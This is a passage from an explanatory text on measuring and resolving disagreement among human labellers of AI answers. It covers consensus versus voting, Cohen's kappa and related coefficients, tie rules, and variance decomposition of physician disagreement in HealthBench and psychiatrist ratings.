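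Once the model accounted for these reasons, disagreements about sarcasm were no harder to resolve than those about people and places. Asking why labellers disagree about each answer is therefore worthwhile, even if the criterion as a whole seems subjective.

Discussion also made workers more accurate on the 25 sentences for which the researchers knew the right answer. Workers who only reconsidered their labels, or who saw other people's labels without discussing them, did not improve detectably. This suggests that the arguments helped, not just the chance to reconsider. But those two groups had only 24 and 26 people, and the accuracy figures left out anyone who chose "irresolvable".

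The gain can be much larger when a task has a definite answer and workers can argue back and forth. In *Cicero* (2018), several turns of argument raised individual workers' accuracy on a word-association game from 66.7% to 98.8%.

### Majority vote or consensus

Medical researchers have compared votes with discussion among experts. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) studies the grading of diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded each photograph separately on a five-point scale, then discussed every disagreement until all three agreed. Krause and colleagues call this adjudication, a term that more often means a decision by one senior person.

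The specialists' consensus was that 210 of 1,813 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their original grades would have missed 25 of these, or 11.9%. Each specialist alone had missed more, between 18% and 26%.

Many disagreements were about small details. Dust on the camera lens, for example, can look like a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which is an early sign of the disease. Through discussion, the specialists also found that they were using different rules. For a related condition, some had counted deposits up to twice as far from the centre of the retina as the protocol allowed. A vote would have combined the two rules without anyone noticing, but the discussion led the specialists to regrade the photographs that might be affected.

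An AI system that graded the same photographs appeared to improve more when the researchers scored it against the consensus labels than against the majority labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, an early version scored 0.942 against the consensus labels and 0.952 against the majority labels, and an improved version scored 0.986 against both.

The 11.9% comes from comparing the three specialists' original grades with their own consensus. No other medical test confirmed that the consensus was right, and another panel might have reached a different one. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing panels in future research. The specialists also discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so they had no chance to correct an error that all three had made.

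A majority vote can fail when an error is easy to overlook. If an AI answer contains a wrong date and each of three labellers independently has a 30% chance of noticing it, a majority will notice it only 22% of the time, which is worse than one labeller working alone. At least one of the three will notice it 66% of the time, and in a meeting that person can show the others. Votes work much better against random slips. If each labeller is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97% of the time.

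### Comparing the alternatives

Suppose five labellers judge an answer with a wrong date. Three pass it, and two fail it because they noticed the date.

| Method | What happens to the answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | It passes | The minority's evidence has no effect |
| Decision by a senior person | It fails if that person notices the date or reads the minority's reasons | One person decides every disputed answer |
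| Reconciliation meeting | The two show the others the date, and it probably fails | People may give in to pressure |
| Anonymous rounds | The others read the two labellers' reasons and can change their labels | The process is slow and needs an organiser |
| Keeping the disagreement | The record shows three passes and two fails | Oversights look the same as differences of opinion |

Voting is the easiest method to run on a large scale. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reduced the number of labels needed by adding labellers only when necessary. Two people first labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more joined, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. For example, if the first pair agrees on 80 of 100 samples and 8 remain undecided after four labels, this method takes 256 labels, compared with 300 if three people label everything. However,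 nobody rechecks a sample when the first two labellers make the same mistake.

A majority label also hides how divided people were. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from AI models with those of three people. On average, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher when the comparison used the majority label instead of each person's own labels, although the models' output did not change.

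Asking a senior person to decide takes less time than a meeting, and it makes sense if that person knows something the labellers don't. In Schaekermann and colleagues' study, groups were more likely to agree on the wrong label when they said that a case needed more expertise. But in the earlier example with 22 disputed answers, the senior person's decisions could change the score by up to 22 percentage points, and nobody would know whether another expert would have decided differently.

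The Delphi method is the best-known method with anonymous rounds, and organisations often use it for forecasts. Experts answer a questionnaire and give their reasons. A facilitator sends round a summary of the responses, and the experts can then revise their answers. The process ends when everyone agrees or after a fixed number of rounds. Participants can't defer to a senior colleague if they don't know who wrote what, but the facilitator has considerable influence over which arguments they see. Schaekermann and colleagues kept workers anonymous but let them read every argument.

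Researchers who keep the disagreement can report results separately for clear and disputed cases, showing differences that a single average would hide. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each AI response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. With two-way labels, an automated grader's agreement with the most common human label was 0.93 on the unanimous responses, but only 0.755 where no more than two people had agreed.

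*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find and fix unclear rules, then collected five independent labels for each item and treated the remaining disagreement as genuine. In support, it reports that all five labellers chose different labels for only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence that the rules were clear, because a rule with two possible readings would split labellers between two labels, not five. Some of the remaining disagreements could also be oversights.

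### Seniority and oversights

The main objection to meetings is that people may defer to whoever is most senior or confident. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019), in *Laughter and the Chair*, report that members of grant panels anchor their scores to those announced by the reviewers assigned to an application. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funding round in which scientists, patients and other reviewers appeared to agree more after discussion, but participants also reported perceiving a "hierarchy" among themselves.

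Labelling teams can have a hierarchy. In Geiger and colleagues' project, students labelled for course credit under a leader who had the final say. If a student changes a label, the record usually doesn't show whether the leader's argument convinced them or they just gave in.

This objection is weaker when the disagreement comes from an oversight. The most junior person can point to a missed sentence, and everyone else can check that it is there. According to Geiger and colleagues, most of their disagreements came from oversights, and a vote would often have kept the mistake. Seniority is a bigger concern when people have read the same words but interpret the criterion differently, because there may be nothing to check.

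Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether groups followed the majority. When two people disagreed with one, the group adopted the majority's label about half the time. Otherwise, it adopted the minority's label or failed to agree. The researchers take this as evidence that their procedure discouraged groupthink. However, because they combined minority wins with failures to agree, the result doesn't show that a lone dissenter was as persuasive as a majority.

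They also found that groups were more likely to agree, and to agree on the right label, when some members wrote much more than others. Perhaps the person who had found the decisive evidence did most of the explaining. The workers were strangers with pseudonyms, so the experiment can't show what happens when one member manages the others.

Meetings also take time and may not change many results. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

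Some precautions make it easier to correct oversights without giving senior people too much influence. Labellers can write down their reasons before the meeting, the most senior person can speak last, and everyone can submit their revised labels privately. The team can also record why each label changed. Suppose a senior and a junior labeller disagree on 22 answers, 15 because one of them missed something and 7 because they interpret the criterion differently. If they settle on the senior labeller's original label for 8 of the 15 oversights and all 7 differences of interpretation, both have corrected mistakes, but they have adopted only the senior labeller's reading of the criterion. The team can then write that reading into the guidelines, where others can challenge it, or report how the score would change under the junior labeller's reading.

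## Measuring agreement between labellers

Even when labellers work independently, their measured agreement depends on which statistic researchers use. The same set of labels can give 0.90, 0.44 or 0.88 under different statistics, all correctly calculated.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the number of items on which two labellers gave the same label, divided by the number they both labelled. It is easy to understand, but some of the agreement can come from chance. Suppose two people label answers as correct or wrong without reading them, and each picks "correct" 90% of the time. Both will pick "correct" for 81% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9) and "wrong" for 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

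Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of agreement, and Pe is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each labeller used each label. The top of the fraction is how far the labellers' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. It would be about 0 for the two people who didn't read the answers.

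Kappa depends heavily on the mix of good and bad answers. In both of these sets, two labellers agree on 90 of 100 answers:

| | Mostly good answers | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both say correct | 85 | 45 |
| Both say wrong | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first says correct | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says correct | 5 | 5 |
| Po | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pe | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each labeller called 90 answers correct, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. In the second set, each called 50 correct, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

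Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. The low kappa makes more sense if we look only at the answers labelled wrong. In the first set, the labellers called 15 answers wrong between them but agreed on only 5. In the second, they called 55 wrong and agreed on 45. This is a good reason to trust the first set less for finding bad answers. The disagreement matters less if we only want the pass rate, which both labellers put at 90%.

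The problem grows as AI systems improve. Suppose each of two labellers independently gives the right label 95% of the time. If half the answers are good, kappa will be about 0.81. If 95% are good, it will be about 0.45, even though the labellers are just as accurate. A fall in kappa from one year's evaluation to the next may therefore mean only that the answers got better.

### Other coefficients

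Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of labellers, as long as every item has the same number of labels. Po becomes the share of labeller pairs who agree, averaged over the items, and Pe is calculated from everyone's pooled labels. It suits projects in which different people label different items. With two labellers, it equals Scott's pi, an older coefficient.

Pooling makes a difference if one labeller is stricter than the other. If all 10 disagreements in the first set were answers that only the first labeller called correct, Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.46, while Fleiss' kappa would stay at 0.44. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* (1986) recommends first testing whether labellers use the labels in different proportions.

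Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It handles missing labels, so it suits projects in which each person judges only some of the items. It also works for ordered or numerical scales, because researchers can make large differences count more than small ones. For two labellers and unordered labels, it is almost the same as Scott's pi.

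Randolph's kappa assumes that chance would produce every label equally often. With two labels, Pe is always 0.5 and kappa is 2Po − 1, so the mix of good and bad answers has no effect. It suits tasks in which labellers don't have to give each label a set number of times. But it is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information about rare labels. It also depends on how many labels the guidelines offer: at 90% agreement, adding a third label that nobody uses would raise kappa from 0.80 to 0.85.

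Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement (Pe) in another way. With two labels, Pe is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of answers that labellers called correct. This is never more than 0.5, and it shrinks as the labels become more lopsided, whereas Pe in Cohen's kappa grows. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, favour AC1 when one label dominates. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports it alongside kappa for the same reason.

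The two sets of 100 answers give these values:

| Measure | Mostly good answers | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement, as a proportion | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

AC1 avoids the paradox but can be high even when labellers never agree on which answers are wrong. Suppose two labellers judge 100 answers. Both call the same 90 correct, and each calls a different 5 of the other 10 wrong. Kappa is −0.05, while AC1 is 0.89, slightly higher than in the first set. AC1 is a reasonable choice if agreement on the common label is what matters, but a poor one if the purpose is to catch rare errors.

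For numerical ratings, such as scores from 0 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between labellers and random error. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, list four questions that determine which version to use:

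- Did the same people rate every item?
- Do those people stand for a larger population of labellers, or are they the only ones of interest?
- Does the figure concern one person's rating or the average of several people's?
- Do the ratings have to match, or only put the items in the same order?

The choice of ICC version can change the result a lot. If the ICC for one person's ratings is 0.50, the ICC for the average of three people's ratings is 0.75, and a paper could report either. If one labeller gives every answer exactly two points less than another, the consistency version of the ICC is 1, as is the ordinary correlation between their ratings, even though they never give the same score. Geijer and colleagues also repeat a suggestion to use at least 30 varied items and three labellers. Variety matters because the ICC falls when all the answers are about equally good, much as kappa falls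 when nearly all of them pass.

### Low and undefined kappas in recent studies

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged five AI models' answers to 200 medical questions. The physicians saw a reference answer but did not discuss their judgements. Averaged over all 45 pairs of physicians, percent agreement ranged from 80.1% to 89.1% across the models, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.555 to 0.656.

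Physicians agreed most often on the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but kappa was higher for the larger Gemma 3 27B. Percent agreement was 89.1% for the small model, with a kappa of 0.618, and 82.9% for the larger one, with a kappa of 0.656. The likely reason is that only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so physicians would often agree by chance that an answer was wrong. This is the prevalence problem with bad answers in the majority. The confidence intervals of the two kappas overlap, so their order might be different with other questions.

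Physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and Philipp and colleagues left those cases out of the agreement figures. In the full benchmark of 3,800 questions, the typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The agreement figures therefore give slightly too little weight to hard cases. The physicians agreed much less about which questions were hard (alpha = 0.208).

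Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, provide more extreme examples. Their benchmark tests whether AI assistants know when to apply a preference they remember about a user, such as a taste for expensive coffee, and when the situation calls for ignoring it. Two people independently checked a sample of the test material:

| Question for the labellers | Judgements | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
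|---|---|---|---|
| Should the preference guide the answer here? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Does the user still have this preference? | 400 | 100% | Undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Do the two situations make a fair comparison? | 200 | 99.50% | 0.000 |

For the second question, both labellers always said yes, so observed and chance agreement are both 100% and the formula for kappa becomes zero divided by zero. For the third, one labeller rejected three requests and the other rejected six, with none in common. For the fourth, one labeller accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. If one labeller gives every item the same label, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero or undefined regardless of how the other labels the items.

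Kappa is high for the first question because the researchers designed about half the situations to call for using the preference and half to call for ignoring it. The sample had too few bad items to test whether the labellers would recognise the same ones, so the low kappa values do not show that they were careless.

Papers sometimes mishandle cases where kappa is undefined. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two labellers agreed about all 14 models. With complete agreement, kappa is 1 if the labels vary between models and undefined if every model gets the same label, so it can't be 0.

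### How ties change the figure

In side-by-side comparisons, researchers have to decide whether to count it as disagreement when one labeller calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Suppose two labellers judge the same 100 comparisons. They pick the same winner in 50, both call a tie in 10 and pick opposite winners in 10. In the other 30, one calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

| Treatment of a tie against a winner | Agreement |
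|---|---|
| Disagreement | 60% |
| Half an agreement | 75% |
| Leave out every comparison with a tie | 83% |
| Full agreement | 90% |

Hwang and colleagues report 55.0% agreement between experts under their strictest rule and 82.9% under a more lenient rule applied to the same labels. They say the lenient rule gives half credit when only one expert called a tie. But half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise the figure only to 77.5%, so the actual calculation must have given more credit than that. Full credit would fit, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons. WebGPT's labellers had 73% agreement under a half-credit rule, so comparing that figure with 55.0% doesn't show that they were more consistent than these experts.

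A tie rule can also affect one statistic and not another. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas written by AI. Pairs of experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was around 0.60. That correction should lower the figure, so the two statistics must have treated disagreements differently. The paper counts ties as half votes, so alpha probably treated it as a smaller disagreement when one expert chose a tie and the other a winner than when they chose opposite winners.

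Researchers also need a rule for choosing the final label when two labellers disagree. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines a collection of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two experts. The experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. A one-to-one split has no majority, so any "majority" label for those comparisons comes from an arbitrary convention.

### Merging scale points

Merging neighbouring points on a scale can raise percent agreement and never lowers it. Suppose two labellers rate 100 answers as good, acceptable or poor. Both choose "good" for 40, "acceptable" for 20 and "poor" for 10. For another 20, one chooses "good" and the other "acceptable", and for the last 10, one chooses "acceptable" and the other "poor". Neither labeller is stricter overall.

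| Labels used in the calculation | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Good, acceptable, poor | 70% | 0.50 |
| Good or acceptable, poor | 90% | 0.61 |
| Good, acceptable or poor | 80% | 0.60 |

The best way to merge rating categories before measuring agreement depends on the result that researchers plan to publish. If they will report the share of answers that were at least acceptable, the relevant figure is how often labellers agreed on whether an answer was at least acceptable. If they try several ways of merging and report the one with the highest agreement, the figure will overstate how well labellers agreed.

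Weighted kappa keeps all the points on the rating scale and counts close ratings as partial agreement. Linear weights penalise a disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two ratings, and quadratic weights in proportion to the square of that distance. In this example, kappa is 0.50 without weights, 0.60 with linear weights and 0.72 with quadratic weights.

Weighting kappa doesn't solve the prevalence problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated the form of legal summaries. They gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11 because one rating was so common.

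Measured agreement also depends on the unit of comparison. Lu and colleagues' labellers also marked which of four possible replies were acceptable in each situation. They agreed on 87.7% of the individual replies, but chose the same set of replies in only 62.0% of situations. With three or more labellers, researchers can count agreeing pairs or unanimous items. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 comparisons. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of comparisons. If the experts had chosen between the two reports at random, the figures would have been about 50% and 25%.

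### Comparing similar systems

Labellers agree less when the systems they compare are close in quality. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on 55.3% of comparisons between the two best systems and 73.1% of comparisons between the best and the worst. The experts and instructions were the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the choice of systems.

*ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its automated grader agreed with people more often when the grader's scores were further apart. They chose the same winner in 46.7% of comparisons where the scores differed by less than two points, and in 87.0% where they differed by more than ten. People who judged the same pair agreed with each other 59.1% of the time, although this figure is based on only 154 pairs.

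Labellers agree less when the systems they compare are similar, and a strict tie rule strengthens this effect because similar systems produce more ties. In the Arena data that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* analyses, the median tie rate was 21.1% for closely matched models and 11.4% over all well-sampled pairs. Researchers could therefore raise their agreement figure just by adding a very weak system to the comparison. Low agreement between labellers who compare two leading systems may mean only that the systems are about equally good.

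### Self-agreement and shared mistakes

Labellers can also disagree with their own earlier labels when they see an item again. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), labellers repeated their exact rating for 82% of duplicated questions on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Labellers may remember their first label, so self-agreement can be higher than it would be after a longer gap.

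Self-agreement, or how often labellers repeat their own labels, helps to explain why labellers disagree with each other. Suppose each labeller has a settled view of whether every answer passes, but enters the wrong label one time in ten. Each will give an answer the same label twice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and two labellers with identical views will agree with each other equally often. If they agree on only 65% of answers, mistakes can't explain all of the disagreement, and they probably hold different views about some answers.

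Neither kind of agreement shows that the labels are right. If two people agree on 90 of 100 yes-or-no labels, exactly one of them is wrong about each of the other 10, so their average accuracy is at most 95%. It could be much lower, because both could be wrong about any number of the 90 labels they agree on.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Time pressure can do the same, because people who rush tend to rely on the same superficial cues.

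Two labellers can agree with each other and still contradict the label they are checking. In 16 of the 200 pairs that Lu and colleagues' labellers checked, both said that the preference applied in the situation where the benchmark's label said it didn't, and didn't apply where the label said it did. All 16 were among the 107 pairs that the researchers had revised before the check, so the revisions may have reversed the correct answer. Measuring agreement between the labellers without comparing their answers with the original labels wouldn't have revealed this problem.

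### "Moderate" and "substantial" agreement

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the scale as poor (0 or less), slight (up to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (anything higher). Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary.

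Words such as "moderate" and "substantial" make agreement figures seem more comparable than they are. In the set of mostly good answers, agreement is "moderate" by Cohen's kappa, "substantial" by Randolph's and "almost perfect" by AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013) gives an example from real data, in which one pair of clinicians' diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Geijer and colleagues warn that this verbal scale is inappropriate for AC1. *AnyGroundBench* (2026) nevertheless uses it to call AC1 values between 0.782 and 0.947 "substantial to near-perfect".

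The verbal labels also don't show how uncertain the figures are. With 100 answers and a kappa of 0.44, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, so the true agreement could be anything from "slight" to "substantial".

Whether a kappa is high enough depends on what the labels are used for, even when the kappa is estimated precisely. Labels with many random errors may be good enough to compare two systems' average scores over thousands of answers, but not to decide whether one piece of medical advice is safe.

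### What to report

Readers need the following information to interpret an agreement figure:

- How many people labelled each item, who they were, and whether they worked independently and before any discussion.
- How many items the figure covers, how the researchers chose them, and which systems produced them.
- How often each labeller used each label.
- Percent agreement and a named coefficient, including any weights or the version of the ICC.
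- The rules for ties, abstentions, missing labels and merged scale points.
- A separate figure for each criterion, since people may agree about correctness and disagree about helpfulness.
- A confidence interval and the source of uncertainty it covers. Philipp and colleagues' intervals, for example, allow for a different sample of questions but not for a different group of physicians.
- Any evidence of self-agreement, and any check of the labels against an outside source.

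When two labellers apply a yes-or-no criterion, the most useful figures to publish are the counts of the four possible pairs of labels. Readers can then calculate percent agreement and every version of kappa, alpha and AC1, and see how often the labellers agreed on the bad answers.

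## Why qualified labellers disagree

An agreement figure shows how often labellers disagree but not why. The labellers may differ in strictness, the criterion may be vague, or the case may be hard to judge because the question leaves something out or the answer is borderline. Hiring more labellers helps with only some of these causes.

### Splitting up the variation

Variance decomposition estimates how much each cause contributes to the variation in labels. Suppose labellers mark whether answers meet certain criteria, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The variance of the labels is 0 if they are all the same and 0.25 if half are 1s and half are 0s. A statistical model estimates how much of that variance depends on who gave the label, how much on the criterion, and how much neither explains.

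Percentages of variance are easy to misread. If half the labellers pass 80% of answers and the other half pass 70%, with no other systematic differences, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, and the variance between labellers is 0.05², or 0.0025. Labellers therefore account for only 1.3% of the variance, even though the choice of labeller can change the pass rate by ten percentage points.

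### HealthBench and its physicians

The largest decomposition of this kind uses data from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI answers to health questions. HealthBench has 5,000 realistic conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging the answers. There are 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark.

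Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is its total divided by the most points it could have earned, and a negative total counts as zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user whose patient has haemophilia, is bleeding heavily and has falling blood pressure. The answer earns 7 points for mentioning fluids. It misses the 10 points available for telling the user to call for help straight away and the 8 for giving a drug dose, and it loses 10 points for failing to direct the user to emergency care. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the score is zero.

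This rubric penalises the same omission twice, which may be sensible in an emergency. But *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench for not clearly explaining why some points carry more weight than others.

To check its automated grader, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met some of the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. Physicians said the criterion was met in 77.0% of judgements and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two people who each said yes at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% of cases, so chance-corrected agreement was a little under 0.4.

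| Source of variation in the labels | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the label | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it concerned | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that few disputes arose because some physicians were consistently stricter than others. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. Strictness could still matter in a small evaluation, because the physicians' underlying pass rates had a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. A fairly strict physician and a fairly lenient one could therefore differ by 13 points.

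The 15.8% mostly reflects that some criteria were easier to meet than others. This doesn't have to cause disagreement, because physicians could all agree that nearly every answer meets one criterion and fails another. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the disputes instead of the labels, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the method. Criteria that required value judgements caused more disputes, but the effect was small.

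Clear criteria may still matter, because these judgements covered only 34 criteria that applied to many conversations. OpenAI had chosen them because physicians agreed on their importance. Vaguer criteria, or criteria written for a single conversation, might cause more disputes.

### What the remainder can mean

The 81.8% remainder includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement, because the model has no term for the answer itself. If two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference is part of the remainder.

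The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of the split. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, their disagreements contribute half of that, 0.11, to a total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the small part due to strictness leaves about 0.106, nearly three-quarters of the remainder. The other quarter or so probably reflects differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

Even the part that is disagreement could have several causes. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't distinguish one-off mistakes from lasting differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined a borderline type of breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the remainder, but this is a guess.

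Other studies differ on whether labellers are consistent with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on strong preferences because people's slight preferences were too inconsistent when they judged the same answers again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar pairs of answers were, and their ratings were stable when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay. However, their agreement with one another on similarity of meaning was low (alpha = 0.329). People who are consistent with themselves but not with each other probably have different standards.

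Another limit is that 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two labellers, which is too few to tell whether physicians disagree a little on every case or are evenly split on some. If 87% of physicians would choose one label and 13% the other in every case, two physicians picked at random would disagree about 23% of the time. They would disagree about as often if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. A larger panel would usually produce a clear majority in the first situation, but not on the evenly divided cases in the second.

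Yes-or-no labels can also force labellers to choose when they have no clear preference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes labelling errors from cases where a person finds several labels defensible but can give only one. A physician who could accept either "met" or "not met" may pick one this time and the other next time.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", which goes further than their evidence. They tested many possible explanations, including medical specialty and the text of the answers, and found that each explained little of the disagreement. The rest might still have causes that better data could reveal.

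### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The clearest clue concerns the questions. Physicians had separately tagged some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared the disagreement rates:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
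| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a dispute (the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones) were 0.39 for conversations with missing context or ambiguous wording and 0.15 for those with no uncertainty. The odds ratio, calculated before rounding, was 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

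Physicians may disagree about an answer when the question leaves out details about the patient. If a user asks what is causing a headache and says nothing else, one physician may imagine a tired office worker and another a patient with a head injury. They could then disagree about whether the answer was urgent enough, even if they would agree on how to treat each patient. Weak evidence for a treatment need not cause disagreement, because physicians can agree that a good answer should state that the evidence is weak.

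But the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disputes, so most of the variation must have other sources. The comparison is also observational, so conversations with missing context may have differed in other ways, such as which criteria applied to them. A stronger test would be to add the missing details to some of the questions and check whether physicians then agreed more often.

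### Three psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They scored eight qualities of each answer from 1 to 5. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising, then worked alone without knowing which model had written each answer.

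Reliability was poor for all eight. The intraclass correlation for one person's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is poor under a common guideline. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least about answers on ADHD, although the average deviation differed by only about 0.14 points.

Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", or how clear an answer was about the limits of AI. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while psychiatrist A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4. Random mistakes would not produce such a regular pattern.

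In interviews afterwards, C reported giving high marks only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues trace these differences to the three psychiatrists' broader clinical frameworks. A looked first for possible harm, B cared most about whether the answer would encourage someone to seek help, and C emphasised cultural context and applied the strictest standards.

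The evidence that labellers applied different standards is strong on boundaries but weaker elsewhere. Jafari and colleagues argue that C's ratings were coherent because C also gave the highest scores for potential harm. But they describe 5 as the best score on the scales and later treat a high harm score as meaning more harm. If 5 was the best score for harm too, C considered the answers less harmful than the other labellers did, which doesn't fit their argument.

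The explanations also came after the ratings, so they may partly be rationalisations. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts who had scored business proposals described their criteria, and the researchers used these descriptions to adapt a language model to each expert. Adding the criteria made the model worse at predicting the scores of seven of the nine experts. This may be partly due to the small model or the method, but the experts' stated criteria may not have captured how they really judged.

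Missing context may also have contributed. B pointed out that labellers have to picture the person receiving the answer, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." This problem, which also arose in HealthBench, could make psychiatrists with identical values give different ratings.

### Do the two studies conflict?

In HealthBench, the choice of physician explained almost nothing (2.4%), while Jafari and colleagues consider the differences between psychiatrists decisive. These findings are compatible, partly because the 2.4% reflects only how strict each physician was overall. A physician who is strict on some criteria and lenient on others can look average overall. In the Jafari study, psychiatrist C's average rating was 1.7 points below psychiatrist A's on boundaries but only about half a point below across all eight qualities.

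Borgohain and Mariathas partly checked for this by letting their model give each physician a separate standard for each criterion. These personal standards accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variance previously attributed to the criterion, so they may explain around 8% of the total. That is more than overall strictness explains but far less than the residual variance, which did not change. Different frameworks could still matter if they affect how physicians judge particular cases.

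The tasks also differed. The HealthBench physicians gave yes-or-no answers about fairly specific points, while the psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy on a five-point scale. The same people can agree well on one task and poorly on another, as the physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study did when they judged whether answers were correct and how hard the questions were.

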